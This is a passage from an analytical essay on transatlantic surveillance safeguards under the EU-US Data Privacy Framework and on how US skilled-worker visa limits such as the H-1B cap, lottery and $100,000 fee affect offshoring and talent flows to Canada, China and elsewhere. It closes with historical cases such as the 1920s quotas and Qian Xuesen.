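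Britain had to qualify separately, and the UK Government sent the US Attorney General a paper on its safeguards for Americans' data. Britain's designation took effect on 12 October 2023, the same day its own rules began to allow transfers, according to *Executive Order 14086*, the US Department of Justice's page of documents on the order.

The order's tests of necessity and proportionality apply to everyone, and only its complaint system depends on designation. An early commentary, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Initial Comments on the Attorney General’s Finding of “Reciprocal” Privacy Protections*, goes too far when it says that none of the framework's safeguards apply unless European agencies protect Americans well enough. A Chinese citizen in Shanghai benefits from the tests on paper but has nowhere to complain if the NSA ignores them. In Keohane's terms, redress is specific reciprocity,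 while the tests are a one-sided limit.

The condition was also easy to meet. The same commentary reports that the Justice Department knew American safeguards were stricter in some ways than those of EU members. The department designated the EU anyway, reasoning that democracies may protect privacy in different ways. It relied mostly on existing protections, such as the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, so the condition probably changed very little about how European agencies worked.

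### What changed in practice

The order's text is good evidence that European law changed American rules, since Washington had no other obvious reason to build a complaint system around foreign data protection authorities. The evidence that European law changed surveillance itself is much weaker. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that Section 702 had 246,073 targets in 2022, and the figure for 2025, three years after the order, was 42 percent higher.

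This does not prove that the agencies broke the rules, because the targets live all over the world and new threats can justify new targets. But the order did not shrink the programme that had worried the Court of Justice most. It also let agencies keep using every lawful interception technique, as long as they followed its safeguards. The agencies therefore probably lost little intelligence, which helps to explain why Washington agreed.

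Europeans cannot easily check whether the agencies apply the tests honestly. The government has kept secret the court ruling that renewed Section 702 in March 2026. By late November, its publication was 72 days overdue and a privacy group had sued to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework soon after it began. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that American agencies should have to get independent approval before collecting Europeans' data in bulk. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected his whole case on 3 September 2025.

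The General Court's ruling on independence relied on the guarantees in Biden's order and the Attorney General's regulation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the court added that a body outside the judiciary can provide effective protection if its guarantees are substantially equivalent to those EU law requires of a court. It also held that judicial review after bulk collection was enough, and that the new review court provided it. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* notes that the judges also pointed to other watchdogs, including the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

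By then that board lacked a quorum. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one member. Two of them sued, and a district judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court blocked the order reinstating them. Biden's order asks the board to review the complaint system every year and certify publicly whether it works properly. It also requires the Attorney General to consult the board when choosing the review court's judges.

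The General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in July 2023, so it did not have to consider the board's collapse. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that this departs from earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, which required judges to consider later developments too. If the higher court returns to the earlier approach, the Commission's decision will be much harder to defend.

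Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. One of his four grounds concerns the president's power to secretly add purposes for bulk collection. The notice of appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists the United States as a party alongside the Commission and Ireland, so the American government was now taking part in a European court case about its own surveillance.

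The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. On that date, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. The Commission's next evaluation is due in 2027 (Euronews, 2025).

### The president's power over the framework

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework. This created another problem for the framework because EU law requires independent supervision of data protection. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework.

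Schrems's organisation, noyb, declared in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the framework had "just collapsed". It counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, replied that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. She is right about the FTC, which does not supervise the NSA.

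noyb's other objection bears more directly on surveillance. The review court's independence comes from an executive order, which Trump can change at any time without Congress. noyb had made the same point after the Latombe judgment, in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*. A legal analysis from that autumn, Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, likewise called the framework vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

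Reciprocity protects the order from open repeal. Everyone would notice a repeal at once, and the Commission could respond by suspending the framework, leaving thousands of American companies to find another legal basis for their transfers. Reciprocity works much less well if the agencies secretly interpret "necessary" more and more generously. Snowden's leaks started the Schrems cases, and without another leak Europeans might not learn of such a change for years.

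The Commission's threat to suspend transfers is also limited, because suspension would hurt European companies that depend on American cloud services. After each judgment, the Commission negotiated a replacement instead of trying to stop the flow of data. A victory for Latombe could also leave Europeans worse off for a time. If the EU no longer permitted the transfers, the Attorney General could revoke the EU's designation, and Europeans would lose their right to complain.

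### Europe's own agencies

Americans have long complained that the EU holds them to a standard it does not apply to itself, and the complaint is partly fair. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so EU data protection law generally does not apply when France's foreign intelligence service taps a cable with its own equipment. The Court of Justice has limited governments' power to make telephone and internet companies store data or hand it over, notably in *La Quadrature du Net* in October 2020, but it cannot supervise everything national agencies do.

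Other courts fill part of the gap. Germany's Constitutional Court limited the BND under the German constitution. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* in 2021 that governments may intercept communications in bulk if they have sufficient safeguards, including independent approval at the start. Latombe relied on that judgment to argue that the United States should require such approval too, but the General Court found that the case concerned a different context.

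The EU could not offer to limit French or German interception because that decision belonged to France and Germany, so it bargained with access to its market instead. The United States used its condition on redress to try to bring the national agencies back into the bargain, though the Attorney General applied the condition leniently.

### TikTok and the Chinese state

The same European rule applies to transfers to China. On 2 May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a €530 million fine for TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Most of the fine was for letting staff in China open European users' data remotely without showing that the data had essentially equivalent protection there. TikTok had itself concluded that several Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, differed materially from EU standards. The regulator gave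 TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

The regulator did not find that Chinese officials had obtained European users' data, and TikTok said they had never asked for it. During the inquiry, which began in 2021, TikTok had told the regulator that it did not store such data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had discovered some on Chinese servers that February. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July. If a company can give wrong information for years to a regulator with legal power over it, a foreign government has even less chance of verifying what an intelligence service does with data.

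TikTok appealed, and later in 2025 an Irish court let the transfers continue until it could hear the case. The decision against TikTok brought no visible change in Chinese law or in the Chinese state's power to demand data. If the order to suspend transfers takes effect, it will put some European data further out of that state's reach by keeping it away from China. The Schrems judgments, by contrast, led the United States to write new rules for its agencies.

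The difference probably has more to do with the two governments than with the size of the fines. American technology companies sell to most European businesses and lobby a government that answers to voters and courts. The United States, an EU ally, also had most of the necessary institutions already, and Washington could satisfy the Commission with an order that required little of its agencies. The EU's leverage has not worked on China, which has far fewer companies that depend on European data and has shown no interest in an adequacy decision. China lacks those institutions, and the Communist Party would have to make a much larger concession by accepting independent review of its security services.

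### Agreements among willing states

Some governments have also tried to set common standards without using market access as leverage. In December 2022, the EU and members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data that companies hold. It covers police and intelligence agencies, and its principles call for a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, careful handling of data, transparency, oversight and redress.

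The declaration is not legally binding. It mostly describes what its signatories say they already do, and a government that breaks it faces embarrassment at most. It also covers only data held by companies, so it does little to limit an agency that hacks a phone directly. China and Russia are not OECD members and did not join.

Even so, within months the declaration, which had no enforcement of its own, helped to support a bargain with some enforcement. The US Justice Department cited the declaration as one of its reasons for accepting European safeguards, finding its principles broadly similar to those in Biden's order.

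Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with commercial spyware, software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. More than 20 states, including the United States, joined its first declaration, along with technology companies and campaign groups. A group of states endorsed a voluntary code of practice at the second conference, held in Paris in April 2025.

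Under the code, governments agree to use such tools lawfully and only where necessary and proportionate, with independent oversight. They also agree to help victims and to discourage irresponsible sellers through export controls and their own purchasing. Like the OECD declaration, the code is not legally binding. China, Russia and Israel did not join. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the best-known such tool.

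Israel's absence matters more for this agreement than China's or Russia's. Those two countries can build their own hacking tools, but many smaller governments have to buy them, often from Israeli firms. The signatories can put some pressure on those firms by refusing to buy from any that sell to abusive governments. But the code leaves each government to judge its own purchases and provides for no inspections.

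## Skilled-worker visas and where refused workers go

American governments have made the H-1B visa harder to get three times since 2004. Economists have studied the first two closely and found that jobs and workers moved abroad. They have much less evidence on whether China gained, the question that matters most for the strategic argument.

### The cap and the lottery

Congress created the H-1B visa in 1990 for jobs that require a degree. Most employers compete for 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 reserved for people with advanced degrees from American universities. The cap does not apply to extensions or to new hires at universities, nonprofit research institutes and government laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets*, 2025). Many H-1B workers later become permanent residents.

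Employers register the workers they want each March. If they register too many, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs the programme, holds a lottery. Employers whose workers are selected then file petitions that set out the job and the pay. USCIS has held a lottery for every fiscal year from 2014 onward.

The draw for H-1B visas was random until 2025. Under a rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, the number of entries each worker gets depends on pay, from one at an entry-level wage to four at the top wage level, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

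Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the first weighted lottery, 38.5 percent fewer than the year before but still about 2.5 for each place. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported that 71.5 percent of the winners had advanced American degrees, up from 57 percent. The cap stayed the same, so a country can evidently select better-qualified workers without raising its limit.

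### The cut of 2004 and the refusals of 2017

The cap fell from 195,000 back to 65,000 in 2004, when a temporary increase expired. The immediate loss was smaller than the 130,000 cut, because employers had used only about 78,000 of the capped visas in the last year of the increase. The loss grew with demand, and by 2007 employers were filing far more petitions than there were visas.

In 2017 the first Trump administration refused more petitions without changing the cap. In internal memos, it told officials to stop presuming that an entry-level programming job required a specialised degree, and to stop deferring to earlier approvals when a worker applied for an extension. Refusals rose 41 percent between the third and fourth quarters of that fiscal year.

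The refusal rate for H-1B visas rose from about 6 percent in 2016 to 16 percent in 2018, according to a research brief from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. *U.S. rejecting H-1B visas at record levels* (Hemmadi, 2019) gives higher figures, an increase from 13 to 24 percent in a single year, probably because it leaves out extensions. At Google, Facebook and Microsoft the rate stayed between 1 and 2 percent, so the companies whose research matters most in a contest with China had few of their applications refused.

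### The $100,000 fee and the courts

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that restricted the entry of new H-1B workers unless their employers paid $100,000 for each petition, up from roughly $2,000 to $5,000. The proclamation took effect two days later and was to last a year.

The $100,000 H-1B fee first appeared to cover every future petition. Guidance that USCIS published on 20 October narrowed it to new petitions for workers who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa, according to the law firm Honigman's *USCIS Provides Some Answers, Raises New Questions About the $100,000 H-1B Fee*. A foreign student who graduated in Ohio and took a job there could usually switch to an H-1B without the fee, and her employer would have to pay only if USCIS found that she was not eligible to switch from inside the country. Renewals were also exempt. The Secretary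 of Homeland Security could exempt a worker, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, but under the guidance such exemptions would be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Universities are exempt from the annual cap but still had to pay the fee. Employers outside the cap filed 91 percent fewer petitions for new workers abroad in the fee's first eight months, according to a congressional study described in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). A company that pays an AI engineer several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford the fee, but many postdoctoral researchers earn less than the fee in a year. If the fee was meant to keep out cheap labour while still admitting the best scientists, it was badly designed for laboratories.

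Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the fee. On 23 December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it under the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The US Chamber of Commerce (the main business lobby) and the Association of American Universities appealed. The appeals court heard the case in March 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and was still considering it in September.

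Twenty states had more success in Massachusetts, where a judge ruled on 8 June 2026 that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised. An appeals court in Boston refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation for another year on 18 September. Twelve days later a judge in California also ruled against the fee, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedure.

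By late November the government had suspended the fee while the litigation continued, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The proclamation still stands. Klasko Immigration Law Partners noted that the Massachusetts judgment set aside only the agencies' policy for carrying out the proclamation and did not settle whether employers who had paid would be refunded.

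The administration is also trying to replace the fee with one that is harder to challenge. In August 2026 it proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for graduates already in the country. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) gives the government's revenue estimate as about $8.8 billion a year. That equals the fee on 85,000 petitions, so the government is assuming that employers would still fill every place at the new price. Universities would not pay this fee, which removes the worst feature of the old one. But immigration law limits such fees to the cost of the service, and the proposal counts the costs of several other departments, so it will probably be challenged in court too.

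### What American companies did abroad

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), the economist Britta Glennon studied what multinational companies do when they cannot get the visas they request. She matched visa records with the surveys in which American multinationals must report their staff in each country.

Companies that use H-1B workers differ in many other ways from companies that don't, so Glennon looked at how each group changed after the cap fell in 2004 instead of comparing them directly. Companies that had depended heavily on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates 27 percent more than less dependent companies, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Much of the growth was in China, India and Canada. The dependent companies were also more likely to open operations in new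 countries and to start research there.

The lotteries of 2007 and 2008 gave her a better test, since chance decided which petitions lost. For every petition that lost, companies hired 0.42 people abroad on average, and the most globalised companies hired 0.9. A bank with offices in thirty countries can put the job in one of them, while a start-up in Texas with no foreign office may have to leave it empty or hire an American.

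The lottery makes this unusually strong evidence that the visa limit caused the foreign hiring. But it is weak evidence of how much a rival gained. The average of 0.42 covers all foreign countries, and the person hired in Shanghai or Bangalore may not be the person who lost the lottery. The hires also worked for American companies, which kept the products and profits. China gained wages, taxes and experienced staff who might later move to Chinese companies, but Glennon did not measure whether they moved. Her data also leave out workers who lost the lottery and joined a Chinese company directly.

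The results are also old, because the period she studied ended in 2013, when an American company could expand its research in Beijing without much political trouble. In 2024, Microsoft asked hundreds of its AI and cloud staff in China to consider moving to other countries, and IBM closed its main research operation there. An American company that loses a visa lottery today is probably more likely to choose India. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the large H-1B users that took steps to expand in India after the 2025 fee.

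### What Canada gained after 2017

In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (2023), Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo studied workers rather than companies, looking at what happened in Canada when American refusals rose from 2017. The refusals fell most heavily on certain groups, such as Indians in computing jobs. Canadian applications rose most among those same groups, as we would expect if the American policy was sending people north.

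One study estimated that every four H-1B refusals led to one extra application for permanent residence in Canada, and that total Canadian applications in 2018 were about 30 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Canadian companies that hired the newcomers expanded, and exports made up about 40 percent of their growth. On average, these companies hired one more Canadian-born worker for every two additional immigrants, although the earnings of their Canadian-born staff fell.

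Not all of the increase in immigration to Canada came from American refusals. Canada admitted about 76,000 additional skilled immigrants in 2018 and 2019, according to Brinatti's Hoover Institution brief. If every four refusals led to one application to Canada, 76,000 immigrants would require about 300,000 refusals, roughly twice the shortfall in American approvals by the end of 2018. One application can cover a family, so fewer refusals may have been enough, but some people probably chose Canada without trying the United States first. Canada was also recruiting harder. In June 2017, as American refusals were rising, it began to process work permits for many skilled workers in two weeks.

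Comparing groups partly addresses this problem. The faster permits favoured computing jobs, so they could explain why programmers' applications rose more than accountants'. But they were open to every nationality, so they don't easily explain why the rise was concentrated among nationalities that American officials were refusing.

Brinatti and Guo had to use an economic model to estimate the effects on American workers. In the model, computer scientists born in the United States gained from weaker competition for jobs, while workers in other occupations lost because companies hired less. The overall effect was close to zero. Trade also reduced the computer scientists' gains, because Canadian companies used the redirected workers to compete with American companies for sales. Without trade, those gains would have been up to 25 percent larger.

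These findings are evidence against the limit as a way to help American workers in general. They are weaker evidence that it helps a rival, because Canada is a military ally that shares intelligence with the United States. Canada also had a points system that favoured educated English speakers with job offers, and it did not cap how many of them could become permanent residents. China offers foreign workers hardly any of these advantages, so a ratio measured in Canada cannot be applied to China.

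### How much of the loss goes to the rival

A hypothetical case shows how much the missing Chinese ratio matters. Suppose the United States refuses 1,000 engineers, each worth 1 to the country that employs her, as in the earlier example. Of these, 100 go to work in a rival state, 300 go to third countries and 600 stay where they are, outside the rival. Compared with admitting them all, the United States is down 1,000 and the rival is up 100. The gap between the two therefore moves by 1,100 against the United States, 100 more than if none of the engineers had gone to the rival.

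If r is the share who go to the rival, the gap moves by 1,000 × (1 + r).

| Share who go to the rival | American loss | Rival's gain | Movement of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Refusing skilled workers does most of its damage to the United States even if China recruits none of them. If the United States refuses 1,000 workers and 10 percent go to China, the United States has 1,000 fewer workers and China has 100 more, a relative change of 1,100. Opponents of visa limits often warn that China will recruit the people the United States rejects, but that recruitment accounts for only 100 of the 1,100. Their better argument is that the United States loses all 1,000 workers, including the 900 who do not go to China.

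A refused engineer who is already in the rival state counts towards r, because admission would have taken her away. This is the most likely way for China to gain from the H-1B cap. People born in China received about 12 percent of H-1B approvals in fiscal year 2024, and people born in India about 71 percent. If refusals followed the same pattern and all refused Chinese applicants, and no others, ended up working in China, the gap would move by 1,120.

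The simple sum also leaves out Americans who take the vacant jobs. If 400 of the jobs went to Americans who would not otherwise have done comparable work, the American loss would fall to 600 and the gap would change by only 700. Unless China recruits a very large share of the refused workers, the gap therefore depends far more on how easily American employers can replace them than on how many China recruits.

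Some engineers are more valuable than others, though. If the 100 who go to the rival are the best of the group and add 5 each, while the other 900 add 1 each, the United States loses 1,400, the rival gains 500, and the gap moves by 1,900. A rival can gain a great deal by recruiting a few exceptional people, so an average over all H-1B workers is a poor guide to fields where a few researchers make most of the advances.

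### China's K visa

China began offering the K visa, for young foreigners in science and technology, on 1 October 2025, ten days after the American fee took effect. China had announced the visa in August, before Trump signed his proclamation, so it was not a reply to the fee, though the timing made it look like one. Applicants need a degree in a scientific or technical field from a recognised university or research institute, or a job teaching or doing research at one. Unlike most other routes, the K visa does not require an invitation from a Chinese employer.

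The visa allows exchanges in education, science and culture, as well as business and entrepreneurial activity. At first it was less clear whether a holder could simply take a job. Chinese state media stressed that the visa was not a route to immigration. China does not routinely publish visa figures by category, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many people have used it.

Few refused workers are likely to go to China. Its 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreigners living on the mainland, or 0.06 percent of the population. Permanent residence is hard to get and citizenship is very rare. Most companies there work in Chinese, while an Indian programmer who prepared for a job in California already speaks English, the working language in Toronto, London and Bangalore. India and China also fought a deadly border clash in 2020 and had no direct flights between them for the next five years.

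Many Chinese people objected to the visa. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was 18.9 percent in August 2025, and users of Chinese social media asked why the government was inviting foreign graduates to compete with them for jobs. American programmers have made much the same complaint about the H-1B. The Chinese government can censor its critics, but it still has reason to worry about millions of unemployed graduates, and it needs foreigners less because its own universities train so many engineers.

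The K visa is therefore more useful to China as a supplement. It could help a Chinese laboratory hire a particular Pakistani chemist or Russian mathematician, and a few hundred such people, if well chosen, could matter in a narrow field. It is unlikely to take in a large share of the people refused by an American programme in which most workers are Indian.

### Offers from Canada, Britain and Germany

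Canada has aimed offers at workers in the American visa system. In July 2023 it opened 10,000 work permits to H-1B holders, and applicants filled the quota within two days. This shows that many wanted an alternative, but applicants did not necessarily move, and they already had American visas. In November 2025 Canada's budget promised H-1B holders a faster immigration route and set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers.

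The same budget came with a plan to cut the number of new temporary residents from about 674,000 in 2025 to 385,000 in 2026. Canadians had grown unhappy about housing costs and crowded services. Canada may still want the best workers the United States refuses, but it may no longer admit them as freely as it did in 2018, when Brinatti and Guo measured its response.

Britain is selective in the same way. It offers a visa to recent graduates of leading foreign universities even if they have no job, but has capped applications at 8,000 a year since November 2025. A £54 million fund announced in June 2025 was meant to bring in 60 to 80 researchers with their teams. Britain was also considering lower visa fees for highly skilled people while making its English requirements stricter, according to Built In's *H-1B Policy Shifts Are Fueling a Global War for Tech Talent*. Germany has advertised its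 simpler procedures and high wages to the same people.

These countries compete for the workers that an American limit turns away, so they have no reason to copy it. Their recruitment also harms the United States less than Chinese recruitment would, partly because employers in Toronto have to follow Canadian export controls, which largely match American ones on sensitive technology.

### Where AI researchers work

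AI is the field where American officials worry most about losing people to China. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of these researchers, the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 percent to 28 percent.

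This shift does not show that American visa rules drove researchers to China, since the share of the group who took their first degree there also rose, from 29 to 47 percent. Chinese universities were training far more people, and more of them had good jobs to go to at home.

Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. The study was done too early to show the effect of the $100,000 fee. It also followed people admitted years earlier, so it cannot show how many younger researchers never came.

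A rival may have little need for refused workers, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek illustrates. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford examined the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been at an American institution. Those who had brought back valuable experience, but most of DeepSeek's staff would have been in China whatever the H-1B rules were. American measures aimed at Chinese scientists may have had more effect on who returned.

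The best researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap. A researcher with several well-known papers has a fair chance of getting one. The H-1B matters more for people who are not yet famous, including the new doctoral graduates who do much of the work in laboratories. Officials cannot reliably predict which of these people will be important in ten years.

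If a government kept AI researchers out to slow AI, companies would probably move jobs abroad, as they did in Glennon's study. Large AI companies have laboratories in London, Zurich, Toronto and Bangalore, where a refused researcher could work on the same project with much the same computers. A visa ban might slow start-ups and universities, which lack foreign offices, but it would be a poor way to slow the largest companies.

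### The case for limits

In the 2025 proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, the American government accuses employers of using the H-1B visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The share of H-1B workers employed in information technology rose from 32 percent in fiscal year 2003 to an average of more than 65 percent in the five years before the proclamation, and outsourcing companies became some of the heaviest users of the visa. American staff reported that they had to train their replacements and sign nondisclosure agreements about it to receive severance pay.

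Part of this complaint is about the law itself. An employer must pay an H-1B worker at least the prevailing wage, but for an entry-level job the government sets that wage at about the 17th percentile of local pay in the occupation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments*. An employer that can classify a fairly experienced programmer as entry-level can therefore legally pay her less than most of her American colleagues. The law also generally allows a company to hire H-1B workers soon after laying off Americans.

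Some of the proclamation's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. It cites a 36 percent wage discount for entry-level H-1B positions, but entry-level workers of any nationality earn less than experienced ones. It also describes a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers while announcing over 15,000 layoffs. But approvals can include renewals for existing staff, and the company may have been cutting different jobs from the ones it was filling.

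The proclamation's best evidence is a 2017 study by the economists John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales. They estimated that without immigration, American computer scientists' wages in 2001 would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher, and the number of Americans in the field 6.1 to 10.8 percent higher. The proclamation omits the study's finding that immigration benefited consumers, technology companies and workers whose skills complemented the immigrants'. Still, some American computer scientists did lose out, and Brinatti and Guo's model also shows computer scientists gaining from tighter rules.

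The government also argues that the programme discourages Americans from careers in science and technology and so puts American leadership at risk. If so, a limit reduces American strength now but increases it later, as more Americans train for the vacant jobs. The 2017 estimate gives this some support, because it suggests that thousands more Americans would have worked in computing. But a person who becomes a programmer usually gives up some other skilled job, and training a chip designer takes years. The policy would probably work better if the government funded training as well as charging a fee.

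Rules aimed at abuse would also do less strategic harm than admitting fewer workers. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising the entry-level wage requirement to about the 34th percentile, which would make it less profitable for any employer, whether an outsourcing company or a bank, to underpay foreign workers. The weighted lottery has a similar effect. Both measures tend to select the people whose absence would hurt the United States most, but they also make it harder to hire young scientists whose pay does not yet reflect their promise.

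A country may reasonably accept some loss of relative power for higher wages in one occupation, or because its voters want less immigration. The evidence can only show those voters what they would give up. By Brinatti and Guo's estimates, American workers as a whole gained almost nothing from the 2017 tightening, so it is hard to justify on economic grounds even without considering China. A measure that stopped employers from replacing Americans with underpaid staff would be easier to justify.

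### Promises that states have made about skilled workers

States have been more willing to make binding promises about skilled visas than about spying, as one would expect given that breaches of visa promises are easier to detect. Under the North American trade agreement, the United States admits Canadian and Mexican professionals in listed occupations, and American professionals can work in Canada and Mexico on similar terms. The United States does not cap these visas. Its trade agreements with Chile and Singapore reserve up to 6,800 places within the H-1B cap for citizens of those countries.

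The United States has promised other World Trade Organization members that it will admit up to 65,000 specialised workers a year, the same number as the main H-1B cap. When Congress raised some visa fees at the end of 2015, India complained to the organisation that the increase broke American commitments. India never took the complaint to a dispute panel, so it is still unclear whether a fee can be high enough to break the promise.

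That commitment also limits what Congress can do with the cap. On 1 December 2026 Nick LaLota, a Republican congressman, called for a bipartisan agreement to lower the cap from 85,000 and expand visas for seasonal workers, according to Business Standard's *H-1B visa cap* (2026). Congress could abolish the 20,000 extra places for people with advanced American degrees without breaking the commitment. That would be an odd choice for a government worried about China, because foreigners who have just finished advanced degrees at American universities are among the people whose loss would hurt the United States most.

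## Scientists kept out or driven out

Unlike the H-1B lottery, which ignores where applicants were born, some American limits have singled out scientists for their nationality or because officials doubted their loyalty. These limits are the most likely to send scientists directly to a rival state, because some of these scientists came from one that welcomed them back.

### The quotas of the 1920s

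In 1921 Congress gave each European country an annual immigration quota equal to 3 percent of the people from that country counted in the 1910 US census. The quotas barely reduced arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe, so in 1924 Congress cut them to 2 percent and based them on the 1890 census, which predated most of that immigration. Italian immigration fell by more than 90 percent, but British and Irish immigration fell by only 19 percent. Supporters of the 1924 law wanted to keep out unskilled workers and preserve the country's ethnic mix. The law exempted professors and students.

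*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses a 1956 directory of more than 82,000 scientists to work out how the quotas affected American science. Before 1924, scientists born in Eastern and Southern Europe arrived in about the same numbers as those born in Northern and Western Europe. Afterwards, the first group's numbers fell while the second group's kept growing. If the ratio between the two groups had stayed the same, the United States would have gained another 1,164 Eastern and Southern European scientists. An earlier draft, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), put the number at 1,170.

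About two-thirds of the missing scientists would have come as students or professors, whom the law exempted. The exemption admitted students only to study, so they had little assurance of a career in the country afterwards. The law was also a public sign that their nationality was unwelcome.

The count of missing scientists is rough. The comparison group includes Germans, many of whom fled to the United States after 1933, so it grew for reasons unrelated to the quotas. Russia was the most common birthplace among the Eastern Europeans, and by the end of the 1920s the Soviet government let very few people leave.

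The study's evidence on inventions does not depend on this count. Moser and colleagues compared 332 research fields in the physical sciences where scientists in Eastern and Southern Europe had been active before the quotas with 314 where they had not. Before 1925, American scientists filed about 165 successful patent applications a year in the first group and 188 in the second. Over the next thirty years, the yearly averages rose to 847 and 1,784. After adjusting for differences between fields and years, the researchers estimate that the quotas reduced patenting in the first group by 29 percent.

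To check whether those fields were running out of ideas anyway, the study looked at scientists in Canada, which had no such quotas, and found no significant decline in the same fields. Relative to Canada, the American loss was 32 percent. Canada turned away most Jewish refugees in the 1930s, so it is a poor example of an open country, but it still helps test whether the fields were declining for other reasons. The paper's conclusion cites "roughly two thirds fewer innovations", which its main estimates do not support.

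The missing scientists would have filed only about 6 percent of the missing patents themselves. Most of the loss came from American-born scientists, who patented less in the exposed fields, perhaps because they had fewer people to work with. After the United States refused to readmit the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in 1954, the American share of his new co-authors fell from 60 to 24 percent. But the estimates imply about 38 lost patents for every missing physical scientist, only two of which he would have filed himself. With a loss that large, some of the gap probably has causes other than lost collaboration, such as new industries that happened to draw on the unexposed fields.

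The quotas are good evidence for the premise that a limit harms the state that adopts it, but much weaker evidence about its effect on rivals. Some of the excluded scientists went to Palestine, where 15 from Eastern and Southern Europe arrived in 1925 alone, and helped to build its universities. The study gives no figure for how many ended up working for Germany or the Soviet Union. Congress had passed the quotas to control the country's ethnic make-up, so the loss of patents did not defeat their purpose.

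### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, moved from China to the United States as a student in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 the American military sent him, with the rank of colonel, to question rocket scientists in Germany. In June 1950 the Army revoked his security clearance because it suspected he was a Communist. He had attended meetings of a Communist group in Pasadena, but nobody produced evidence that he had spied.

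Qian announced he would resign from the California Institute of Technology and prepared to leave for China. Customs officials seized his papers, which contained nothing classified, and immigration officers held him for two weeks. In 1951 the government declared him subject to deportation but forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. The government stopped about 120 Chinese scholars from leaving the country in those years.

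The US government lifted Qian's travel ban on 4 August 1955 in exchange for American pilots captured during the Korean War, according to Caltech. He left the next month. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy who had tried to keep him in the country, called this "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian said he did not plan to come back and would do his best to help the Chinese people build up their nation, according to the Nuclear Museum.

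In China, Qian Xuesen became the first director of the defence ministry's missile institute, the Fifth Academy, and led the development of the Dongfeng missiles. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

Any estimate of how many years Qian saved China is conjecture, because we can't observe how its missile program would have gone without him. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and engineers until 1960, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Other scientists trained abroad had also returned to China. China would certainly have built missiles without Qian, but perhaps later or less well.

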